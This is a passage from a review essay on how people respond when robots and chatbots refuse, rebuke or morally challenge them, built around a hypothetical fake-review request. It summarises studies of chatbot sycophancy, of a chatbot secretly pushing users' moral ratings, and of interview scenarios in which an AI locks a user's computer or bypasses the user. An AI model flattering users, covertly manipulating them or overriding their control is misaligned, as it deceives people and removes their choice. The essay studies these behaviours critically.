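In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) studied machines that were themselves mistreated. They had 98 people insult, threaten or swear at voice assistants, which responded by avoiding the subject, showing empathy or counterattacking. People felt less angry and more guilty after the empathetic replies than after the other two.

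Guilt is closer to acknowledgment than anything the satisfaction studies measured, and anger is close to resentment. But the researchers had asked the participants to be abusive, and nobody had to apologize. The comparison also didn't include a calm statement of why the abuse was wrong. So it supports gentleness over retaliation but doesn't show whether an assistant should give a reason or ask for an answer.

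Another experiment comes closer to showing uptake. In 2015, Malte Jung and colleagues had a robot step in when one member of a human team was rude to another, with lines such as "Dude, what the heck! Let's stay positive." Zhu and colleagues report that this made people more aware that someone had broken a norm and helped them resolve the conflict. Noticing the breach is part of uptake, but the result doesn't show whether the rude person accepted the criticism. The others in the room also heard the robot, whereas nobody else is present in Martin's private chat.

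### How severe a refusal should be

Any refusal carries some *face threat*, the damage that an utterance can do to a person's public self-image or sense of being free to act. "I'd rather not" carries much less than "You should be ashamed of yourself." Jackson points out in *Generating Appropriate Responses to Inappropriate Robot Commands* that different phrasings of the same message can have different implications.

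In 2019, Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams tested whether a robot should match the severity of its refusal to the seriousness of the wrong. People liked robots that did so better and found their replies more appropriate. Robots that didn't could seem too harsh. By the same reasoning, a robot that refuses only mildly to help with an assault seems not to have understood the request.

Zhu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that likable robots may also be more persuasive. But the experiment measured perceptions of the robot, not compliance, uptake or acknowledgment, so it shows at most that a well-judged refusal is less likely to cause resentment.

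The evidence on whether politeness persuades people is mixed. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which polite, indirect requests from a robot were especially persuasive to children, another that found no such relationship, and a third, in a healthcare setting, in which politeness made robots less persuasive. They also cite research on human messages, in which direct wording worked better on people who already thought an issue was important, and polite wording worked better on people who weren't yet convinced. By that finding, the assistant should be blunt with Martin if he knows that fake reviews are wrong and is going ahead anyway, and gentle if he hasn't thought about it, but it can't tell which is true from his request.

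In Kuzmenko and Shvai's *When Robots Say No* (2025), 54 participants, mostly young people in Ukraine, read ten scenarios in which somebody gave a robot a risky order. In one, a supervisor asked the robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated capacity. The robot either obeyed, refused while expressing worry about people getting hurt, or refused and suggested something safer, such as fetching a dolly.

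On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with empathy and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. People rated the offer of an alternative as safest and the expression of worry as most empathetic. Both refusals earned much more trust than obeying, but the study didn't test a plain refusal, so it can't show how much the expression of worry or the offer of a dolly added.

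Trust isn't one of the four user responses either. The supervisor was careless rather than malicious, and neither refusal accused him of anything. Kuzmenko and Shvai then built a simulator in which software learns when to refuse, but its simulated people gain and lose trust according to formulas fitted to these ratings. Its results can help compare training methods, but they add no evidence about how real people react.

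### Moral advice and time to think

A robot might do better by giving its moral reason before anyone has done wrong. In *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), Boyoung Kim and colleagues had a robot urge participants to be honest before they got a chance to earn extra money by cheating. The robot based its advice on duty, good character or the responsibilities of a role. Overall, the advice didn't reduce cheating, though preliminary signs suggested that appeals to duty worked better than the others. The measure was again compliance. Because money was at stake, the null result is more relevant to Martin than a high rating for an imaginary robot would be.

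A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that what people do after hearing a moral reason may matter more than how the robot words it. In *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, Wen, Kim and colleagues paid 119 people to count the words "a", "an" and "the" in pages of a book. Between two rounds, participants watched a video of a small robot reminding them to do the job properly. The robot told some that they were "obligated to provide high quality data" if they took the money, and told others what a good research participant does.

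Half of the participants then went straight to the second round. The rest first had to write down what they thought of the robot's words, and then how convincing they found them and why. Each answer had to take at least three minutes and be at least 300 characters long. Those who wrote answers made an average of 3.6 fewer errors in the second round than in the first, while the others made only 0.2 fewer. The Bayes factor for the effect of the writing exercise was about 35. Whether the robot appealed to an obligation or to a role made no apparent difference, although appeals to roles had seemed more effective in an earlier study.

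Of the robot experiments, this one gives the most support to the view that an assistant should ask for an answer. Participants had to treat the reminder as something they could accept or dispute, and their work improved. However, the researchers required them to respond this way, and measured compliance with the reminder. They also searched the answers for words about roles, norms and reflection, but this doesn't show how many people admitted they had been careless.

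Everyone heard a reminder, but nobody spent six minutes writing about something else, so the writers may also have counted better because they had rested their eyes, or because a long questionnaire about data quality convinced them that somebody would check. Martin can also close the window, so an assistant that asks him what he would say to the owner can't make him type 300 characters before he leaves.

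### Shame, and criticism that doesn't feel personal

Zhu and colleagues hope that people can learn from the shame they feel when a robot rebukes them, as they might when a friend does. In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, the philosopher Alexis Elder notes that research on teaching seems to conflict with this hope. In the examples Elder discusses, students take criticism better from a machine because they don't feel that anyone is judging them.

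Elder's first example concerns essays. Students often take a teacher's comments as a personal attack and change as little as they can. When they believe a program wrote the comments, they revise much more and treat the corrections as a game they can win. In her second example, pupils learning a language with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on and later improved a good deal. Elder reports that the researchers suggested the mistakes helped, since a pupil who isn't afraid of looking foolish will attempt more difficult sentences.

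The sources for these examples support them unevenly. The essay research comes from a 2014 Hechinger Report story by the journalist Annie Murphy Paul. Elder uses its figures on how much new text students wrote, but more text doesn't necessarily make an essay better. The language example comes from *The Effect of Personalization in Longer-Term Robot Tutoring* (2018), by Daniel Leyzberg and colleagues. As the title indicates, that study was about tailoring a robot's lessons to the pupil, so it is weak evidence that robots embarrass pupils less than human teachers do. A third source, by Iris Howley and colleagues (2014), is more relevant because it concerns how a tutor's social presence and role affect students' willingness to ask for help. All three are about learning, and a pupil's mistake with a verb isn't a moral offence against anyone.

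Elder considers two ways to reconcile this with the Confucian view. The first is that shame may help with moral lessons but hinder other kinds, which she finds ad hoc. The second is that bad relationships with teachers may make students defensive, and students who trusted their teachers would be less so. She thinks this explanation has some merit, but notes that the students had no affectionate relationship with the software either.

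Elder's own answer is that a robot is like a cartoon of a person. People read the expression on a smiley face without looking for hidden causes. A real teacher gives a student much more to interpret, and the student may decide that she dislikes him or is punishing him for last week. A robot can criticise him without those distractions. Elder argues that this suits the Confucian ideal because people can use the robot to practise mature shame, which comes from imagining someone you admire looking at your conduct and doesn't depend on the opinion of whoever happens to be watching.

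If Elder is right, the assistant might get Martin to reconsider because he doesn't care what it thinks of him. In Fricker's account of blame, he reconsiders because he wants Ruth's respect. Both accounts could be true, but of different critics. A designer who accepted Elder's view would have a reason to make the assistant's objection plain and impersonal, without any hint of disappointment.

The conflict Elder sets out to resolve may not exist, though. None of the studies she brings together measured shame. Jackson and Williams asked onlookers what a robot may do, and the teaching research she describes measured revisions, mistakes and learning. People could easily treat a robot's question as a sign of what is acceptable and still be less bothered by its corrections than by a teacher's. Elder also writes that rebukes make robots more likable, but the experiment behind this claim showed that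 people prefer rebukes that fit the offence.

She proposes experiments that could test her view directly. Researchers could deliver the same rebuke through more and less realistic robots, let some participants get to know the robot first, record signs of shame such as blushing, and see how people behave later. The comparison of humanoid and non-humanoid robots found no significant difference, but perhaps both were simple enough to count as cartoons. A chatbot is a harder case for her theory because, although it has no face to misread, it writes like an articulate adult, and Martin could read as much into its wording as a student reads into a teacher's.

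### Whether people accept a machine as a moral judge

Someone who thinks machines should not make moral judgments may dismiss the reason one gives without considering it. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, asked 555 people about a robot or a human assistant who advises a repairman in a mine. A runaway train will kill four miners unless the repairman diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

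People blamed the robot more than the human, particularly when the advice was to leave the train alone (5.3 versus 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10). They also placed less moral trust in the robot (3.7 versus 4.5 out of 7), though their trust in its competence was no lower overall. So a person might accept that an assistant has all the facts about fake reviews and still not want its opinion on whether to post them.

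Of the 370 people who read about the robot, 38.9 percent indicated that a robot wasn't a proper target of blame, and the researchers excluded them from these figures. Perhaps people who don't think a machine can deserve blame also won't accept blame from one, but the researchers didn't test this. Their participants judged an adviser and weren't rebuked themselves.

People may be more willing to let a machine enforce a rule that somebody else has made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this moral compliance. The term refers to checking whether a company keeps to its ethical standards, not to a user dropping a request. In four of their five experiments, people read about a company whose checker was either an AI or a human, then rated their willingness to buy from it on seven-point scales. When the company was a bank, the rating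 also covered how appropriate the checker's role seemed.

| What the company sold | AI checker | Human checker |
|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Banking | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| Athletic shoes, second experiment | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| The same shoes, from a company whose checker had put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

Nyilasy and colleagues think people prefer the AI because it has nothing to gain from bending the rules. In the banking experiment, participants did suspect the AI less of ulterior motives. If motives explain the preference, it should disappear once people learn that the checker has a record of putting money first. The last two rows of the table come from a test of this prediction. Ratings instead fell by about the same amount for both checkers, and the AI kept its small lead. The researchers conclude that suspicion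 of humans is too strong for one sentence to remove. Another possible reason is that motives are only part of the explanation.

In the fifth experiment, 302 people rated whether an AI called Evalu8 or a person called Everett would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (the person) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be. People were more open to the AI as an enforcer, but even then they leaned slightly towards Everett on average.

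This gives some support to refusals like "I don't write reviews by invented customers for anybody." Martin may accept a general rule from a machine more easily than a verdict on him. But the participants were shoppers judging somebody else's compliance officer, and none had just had a request turned down. The studies measured acceptance of the machine's role, and Martin could easily suspect an ulterior motive, such as the company's fear of being sued.

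Resentment is easier to see in interviews. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people invented conversations in which an AI behaved questionably. In one, a user who has had a rough day asks for a confidence boost, and the AI suggests that people may find the user exhausting. Sixteen of the 28 called this bad behaviour. Many said it was cruel. Some said the AI had criticized the user instead of doing as asked, and others said it was faking concern or meddling in a personal matter.

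Interviewees objected even more often when an AI disabled everything except work on a user's computer for 48 hours to make the user meet a deadline. Twenty-one thought this was bad, and one compared the AI to a baby monitor with a stick. Interviewees were somewhat more forgiving of an AI that bypassed a user and went to a military superior. Twenty condemned it, but five had mixed feelings, mostly because it seemed to be acting for safety.

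The interviewees were reacting on someone else's behalf, and neither the discouraged user nor the overworked one had planned to harm anybody. We therefore can't infer from their anger how Martin would react to a remark about the owner's empty tables. He could still share some of their complaints. He also asked for one thing and got criticism, and he might also think that a program has no place in a quarrel between neighbours. Offering him the letter to the council partly addresses the first complaint but not the second.

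## Experiments in which chatbots discuss the user's own conduct

In most of the robot experiments, people reacted to a scripted line. In a few newer experiments, people discuss a quarrel of their own with a chatbot, which tells them either that they were right or that they behaved badly. They aren't asking for help with anything wrong, so the chatbot has nothing to refuse. The researchers then ask the participants whether they were at fault and should apologize. Their answers are a closer measure of acknowledgment than satisfaction ratings are.

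### How often chatbots take the user's side

Suppose Martin posted the fake reviews last night and tells a chatbot because he feels uneasy. The chatbot could object, or it could assure him that anyone would snap after months of broken sleep. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured this habit in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged at fault. In one statement, a user considers copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

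For the advice requests and the statements, GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action, those that explicitly did not endorse it, and the rest. The approval rate is the share of endorsements among replies in the first two groups. On the advice requests, it averaged about 87 percent for the models and 39 percent for human advisers. On the harmful statements, it averaged 47 percent. With the forum posts, the models had to give a one-word verdict and sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

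These rates leave out most of the replies, because most took no explicit stand. On the harmful statements in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, GPT-5 endorsed the user in 57 percent of the replies that took a stand, but in only about 4 percent of all its replies. The researchers dropped the vaguer replies because human coders often disagreed about whether they implied approval. Approval rates ranged from 22 percent for a Qwen model to 71 percent for DeepSeek's, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

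Li and colleagues found that models usually cite ethics when they refuse to help with something harmful. Martin might therefore get an objection if he asks a chatbot to write the reviews, but reassurance if he has already written them himself.

### Being told you were in the wrong

In their most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a conflict from their own lives that resembled one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party or going to an ex's art show without telling your partner. Each participant then discussed the conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds.

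The chatbot was GPT-4o with added instructions. One version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were polite and empathetic. Neither was supposed to suggest an action unless the user asked about it. For example, the disapproving version could tell a woman that she had treated her brother badly, but it wouldn't tell her to ring him unless she brought that up. The user was free to respond to the criticism, but the instructions didn't tell the chatbot to seek a response.

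Afterwards, participants rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been, and whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read one reply. In one, a man at his brother's house tells relatives that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The disapproving reply said he was in the wrong and should have waited for a better time. The approving reply said he had been thoughtful. The table shows how much approval raised or lowered the ratings compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

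| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for the real quarrels, perhaps because people who were there know things the chatbot doesn't and have more reason to defend themselves.

The published percentages also imply that people who had discussed a real quarrel with the disapproving chatbot rated their own behaviour at about 4.2 on average, slightly on the "right" side of the midpoint, and their willingness to repair at about 4.9. On average, they hadn't accepted the chatbot's verdict but leaned towards making up anyway. People often do this, as when a man rings his brother to end a row that he still thinks his brother started. The repair measure doesn't distinguish him from someone who has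 seen that he was at fault, because it combines a wish to apologize with a wish to make things better.

The participants with imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one. This is the clearest acknowledgment in any of the experiments, because people wrote it in their own words to the person who had been hurt. But the instructions told them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which practically asked for a defence or a confession. It is also easier to apologize to an imaginary person than to a real one. With the real quarrels, the researchers recorded what people said they should do, but not whether they did it.

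Disapproval made the chatbot slightly less popular. After the real quarrels, people trusted the disapproving version less, by 0.43 points for competence and 0.45 for integrity on scales from 0 to 7. They rated its replies 0.46 points lower in quality, and their likelihood of using it again was 0.61 points lower. These drops are much smaller than the drop in satisfaction that Zheng and colleagues found after a direct refusal. The two studies used different questions and participants, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that users may mind a moral disagreement much less than not getting what they asked for. None of these measures shows whether the disapproval made anyone angry.

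### The missing neutral chatbot

Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval. They note that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. So their results don't show how much approval discouraged apologies and how much disapproval encouraged them. They blame flattery in the paper's title, but the benefits of criticism could also explain the results.

A designer deciding what an assistant should say to Martin needs to compare a bare refusal with the challenge. This experiment doesn't show what the challenge would add, since neither response approves of the fake reviews. It is more useful if Martin confesses to reviews he has already posted. If people hear a neutral reply as approval, an assistant may have to say that it doesn't approve in order to avoid endorsing what he did. The robot that asked which computer to knock over had a similar problem.

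It is also unclear which part of the disapproving conversations made the difference. The disapproving chatbot mentioned the other person more often, and it brought up that person's point of view much more often than the approving chatbot, which did so in fewer than 10 percent of its replies. The researchers suggest that flattery may work by keeping people's attention on themselves. If so, an assistant might have much the same effect without passing judgment, by asking, "How did your brother find out about the party?" The experiments can't show whether such a question would be enough, because they always combined the verdict with attention to the other person's point of view.

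Tone seems to have mattered less. In the first experiment with imagined quarrels, half the participants read a reply that sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there". The friendly tone had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

People might discount a chatbot's approval if they knew how freely it gave it. Lawmakers have considered requiring warning labels on chatbots, and Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether they work. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict with the approving version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. A quarter of them saw no label. The others saw one of these messages above the chat throughout:

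- The chatbot is an AI, not a human.
- The chatbot is an AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong.
- The same warning, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first label had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These changes were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings are spread). None of the labels detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

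The labels might still have helped slightly. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. For the two stronger labels, the data are compatible with reductions of up to about 0.2 in how right people felt. So the evidence rules out a large benefit, but not one that meets that threshold.

These results suggest that people can lower their opinion of a chatbot and still leave the conversation feeling vindicated. Every group in the experiment talked to the approving chatbot, so the results don't show whether disapproval would work the same way, so that Martin could call the assistant a prig and still think about the owner. People want to believe that they were right, which gives flattery an advantage over criticism.

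Ibrahim and colleagues give several possible reasons the warnings failed. One is that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. For example, a user can agree that chatbots flatter people without wondering whether this one has just flattered her. The researchers suggest building chatbots that ask questions to help users think through their situation. This would be closer to the challenge, but they haven't tested such a chatbot.

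### Ratings that move in whichever direction the chatbot pushes

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in moral judgment last. The study recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, 47 of whom completed a follow-up about two weeks later. Participants rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly.

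After rating each scenario, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. Half of the conversations were about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. In the other half, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing.

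| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The researchers say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant. Pushing high ratings down and low ratings up also makes the chatbot's effect harder to isolate, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The researchers checked for this by looking at the scenarios the chatbot hadn't discussed. Where the initial ratings of these were high, they hardly changed straight after the conversation but had fallen two weeks later. So the chatbot probably did cause the immediate change, but some of the leniency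 at the follow-up might have appeared without it.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that chatted about pets. The researchers infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but asking them what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

Suppose two participants discuss the teacher with the ruler. One rated the act 8, so the chatbot brings up the pressures on teachers. The other rated it 3, so the chatbot brings up the harm to the student. Both change their ratings. If the right rating is 5, both may have moved closer to it, but the chatbot would have pushed them in the same directions if the right rating were 9.

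An argument can be sound whatever the motive for giving it. A defence lawyer argues for whoever hires her, and a juror may still be right to believe the alibi. So some participants may have accepted a sound point about the student. But a participant who deferred to a confident machine, or got tired of defending a rating of 8, would also have changed the rating, so the ratings don't show which happened. Landes and colleagues' experiments on moral advice make deference a serious possibility.

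To acknowledge a wrong, people also have to apply the reason to themselves. Teng and colleagues' participants judged teachers and managers rather than themselves. Martin could raise his rating of fake reviews from 3 to 7 and still regard his own reviews as an exception because of the vans. Even in the experiment, the change didn't always carry over to the next question. After the chatbot argued for leniency, people considered the act less immoral but wanted to punish it about as much as before.

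The real quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' experiment raise a similar difficulty. The researchers chose types of conflict in which either side might have a point, and assigned the approving or disapproving chatbot at random. Random assignment lets them attribute the difference in people's answers to the chatbot, but it also means that the chatbot condemned some people who had done nothing wrong. If those people became more willing to apologize, they were giving in, and the average doesn't distinguish them from people who had recognized a real fault. The imagined quarrels are better in this respect because the disapproving reply at least agreed with the forum's verdict.

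Researchers could test whether people apologize because they accept an assistant's reason for criticizing them or because the assistant is good at getting apologies. For example, it could criticize some participants who had written an honest bad review and others who had written a fake one. If both groups replied "You're right, I'm sorry" equally often, that would show that the assistant could get people to apologize even when they had done nothing wrong. If the honest reviewers disputed the criticism and the fake reviewers accepted it, that would be much better evidence that people were responding to the reason.

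### Whether a machine's disapproval carries social weight

Martin could lose a friend if Ruth disapproved of him, but not if an assistant did. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared pressure from people with pressure from a machine. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

One group answered without outside influence. A second group answered aloud in a video call with six actors. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors all gave the same answer, one that most people would reject. The other two groups heard these answers in a recorded robotic voice that they believed was an AI. For one of these two groups, the voice added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimizing harm.

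| Source of the answers | Conformity score (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the private form |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

People conformed to the AI that gave reasons about as much as to the six people, and less to the AI that gave none. Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the video calls, more than half of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, with many people agreeing aloud with something they rejected on paper. This rarely happened with the AI. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's moral judgments, while the group mostly produced outward agreement.

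The interviews are consistent with this. People from the video calls talked about anxiety, pressure and a fear of being judged. One person who had heard the AI give no reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me?", and said that a crowd might judge you. Others in that group called the AI a soulless machine or assumed that its training wasn't finished. People who had heard it give reasons were more respectful. One thought that the AI probably had all the moral norms "uploaded into him", and another said that it had made the issue clearer but that the decision was still their own.

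The researchers offer the interviews as illustrations, and their mood questionnaire doesn't confirm the difference. Negative feelings increased after the dilemmas in every group, including the one that answered without any influence, and the increase didn't differ detectably between groups. With only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. It also compared a crowd that gave no reasons with a single machine that did, so the results don't show whether the same reasons would have worked as well or better coming from a person.

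Nobody in this experiment criticized the participants, either. They heard another opinion about strangers on a railway track, which is very different from being told they had treated a neighbour badly. But if the pattern does extend to blame, it would affect both aims of disapproval. Martin would have less reason to admit fault just to please the assistant than to please Ruth, so an admission to the assistant might be rarer but more sincere. The assistant would also lack the influence that, on Fricker's account, a critic gains when the person criticized wants their respect. It would have to rely on its point about the owner's lost customers, and the experiment suggests that people easily dismiss a bare verdict from a machine.

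### The same criticism from a person and from a machine

The most direct way to settle this would be to criticize people for something they had really done, tell half of them that the criticism came from a person and half that it came from an AI, and then measure their guilt, shame, anger and defensiveness. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Cheng and colleagues' second experiment with imagined quarrels had 801 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. This label made no detectable difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, whether the reply approved or disapproved. But believing that a person had written the reply raised participants' moral trust in the adviser by 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 7 and made them more inclined to ask that adviser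 again.

This is some evidence that a machine's criticism can have as much effect as a stranger's. But Ruth isn't a stranger, and the participants had nothing of their own to feel guilty about. The experiment didn't measure guilt, shame or anger, so they may have reached the same conclusion but felt differently about whoever criticized them.

Other comparisons concern performance at work. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, employees read identical feedback and were told whether a person or an AI had written it. Those who believed a person had written it reacted more warmly, were more willing to correct their mistakes and felt more motivated. This seems to conflict with the result from the imagined quarrels. One possible reason is that employees have a continuing relationship with their supervisor, while a user doesn't have to face an assistant again.

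Two further studies deal with the emotions most relevant here, though again in connection with performance. *Shame or Anger?* examines both reactions to negative feedback from an AI or a leader. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* hypothesizes that criticism from a leader is more likely to make employees ashamed than criticism from an AI. That would fit Elder's examples of students who took corrections better from software. But more shame doesn't necessarily lead to acknowledgment. *Shame or Anger?* associates shame with feeling inadequate and wanting to withdraw, and an employee who withdraws hasn't put anything right. Poor performance, such as missing a sales target, also needn't wrong anybody, so even a clear result about shame at work might not hold for a user who has lied about a neighbour.

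*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* concerns moral judgments of other people, not of the participants themselves. Participants considered an employee who refused to help a colleague with a reputation for selfishness. The researchers tested whether a human's evaluation of the refusal would sway participants differently from an AI's. The first experiment produced a null result. Even a clear difference would not have shown how the employee would feel about hearing the same judgment from a human or an AI.

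## Field trials of automated reproof on social media

Laboratory researchers usually stop observing people when the session ends, but on social media researchers can read what someone posts for weeks after a reproach. Several teams have replied to people who had just posted a slur or an insult, then counted their later posts. No researcher had asked these people to misbehave, and they were free to ignore the reply. However, the trials provide more evidence about harm than about acknowledgment, because most teams counted offensive posts without asking people what they now thought of their behaviour.

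### The same words from different strangers

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, studied 242 white men who had directed an anti-black slur at another Twitter user. He included only men who regularly used offensive words and excluded those who seemed to be joking with friends. A control group of 51 received no tweet. Munger sent each of the others one tweet, from an account he ran, reminding them that such language hurts real people.

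Munger kept the wording the same and varied the account that sent it. The account's cartoon picture and name suggested either a white man or a black man. It had either at most ten followers or just over 500, which Munger had bought.

Only the white account with the large following clearly reduced the use of the slur. Compared with the control group, the 50 men it reproached used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day over the next week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month. After two months there was no detectable effect. Because Munger compared each small group with the control group, his evidence that this account worked better than no reproof is stronger than his evidence that it worked better than the other three accounts.

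All four accounts gave the same reason, so the sender's race and popularity should have made little difference if the men had simply weighed it. A black man was arguably better placed to say who gets hurt. The men seem to have cared about who disapproved of them. Fricker's theory of blame allows for this, since wanting a critic's respect can lead a wrongdoer to think again. But a man might also have dropped the slur only so that a popular stranger would stop disapproving of him.

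About 30 percent of the men answered the reproach, some of them with more abuse, which Munger attributes to reactance. The benefit also appeared only among the 158 men who showed neither their name nor their face. Among the other 84, those reproached by a black account with few followers used the slur more. Munger had expected anonymous men to change less, and he advises caution about this difference because people choose how anonymous to be.

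### Disapproval, norms and empathy

Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) varied the message instead of the sender in *Artificial intelligence against hate*. For about six months, their program monitored two Reddit forums for personal attacks and replied to the attackers within minutes. Some replies gently disapproved, for example by recommending "kinder words", some appealed to general norms such as respect, and some reminded the attacker that people of "flesh and blood" were reading. None of them warned about punishment or a damaged reputation. The table shows the share of users' comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after.

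| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General norms | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| No reply | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All three types of reproof did better than silence, and none did detectably better than the others. The largest change amounts to about one fewer attack in every 140 comments. Even that change may have other causes, because the researchers didn't assign users at random, and the users who received no reproof came from other forums. The program also reproved people just after they attacked someone, when some would have calmed down anyway.

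A larger, randomized trial on Reddit from around the same time was less encouraging. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, replied once to each of nearly 3,000 people who had posted an insult, and left more than 20,000 others alone. Some replies thanked people for their opinions and asked them to be civil, while others scolded them with lines such as "stop fighting in here". In the following week, the control group averaged 1.14 insults, and the groups that received replies averaged 1.17 to 1.28. The replies made no detectable difference to whether people insulted anyone again.

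Hemphill and colleagues still conclude that automated replies can work, because frequent insulters posted fewer insults after one than their past behaviour predicted. But the published estimates imply that people whose earlier comments were less than about 5 percent insults posted slightly more insults after a reply. The researchers recommend appreciative replies, although frequent insulters also posted fewer insults after a scolding. On test data, about one in eight of the comments that the detector's language model flagged weren't insults. The researchers added a second check, but some people probably still received a reproach for nothing, as Helen did.

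### Replies written by a language model

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested whether replies tailored to a user's post persuade better than generic ones. The experiment involved 2,664 users of X, formerly Twitter, who had posted hate speech. Some received a generic reply that people had written in advance. Others received one that Meta's Llama 3 model had tailored to their post. Each reply either asked for empathy with the people under attack or warned of consequences, such as damage to the user's reputation.

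| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the generic warning clearly reduced hateful posts, by about one per person. After adjustments for users' earlier behaviour, people who received tailored warnings posted 0.84 more hateful messages than those who received generic ones. Tailored appeals to empathy did worse than generic appeals on toxicity, a computer's estimate of how rude or disrespectful someone's posts are. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers made many comparisons, so either could be due to chance. The trial also can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of having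 a machine write the reply.

Bär and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived, but did not ask them about this. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) takes a more favourable view of tailoring, but warns that people could use the same techniques to manipulate or deceive others at scale.

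The warning that worked may have done so without making anyone care about the people they had attacked. Telling people that their posts could damage their careers is closer to what Darwall calls goading than to a moral demand, although the sample warning also called the post hate speech. People deleted their posts, the nearest thing in the trial to making amends, less often after an appeal to empathy than after no reply at all.

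That is discouraging for an assistant that hopes to move Martin by mentioning the owner's lost customers. But in a newer trial, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues randomly assigned four kinds of reply to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (2025), they report that asking people to see things from a minority's point of view reduced hate speech and its spread. The recent evidence on empathy is therefore divided, and a designer can't assume that describing the victim's side will work or that it will backfire.

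### A pause before posting

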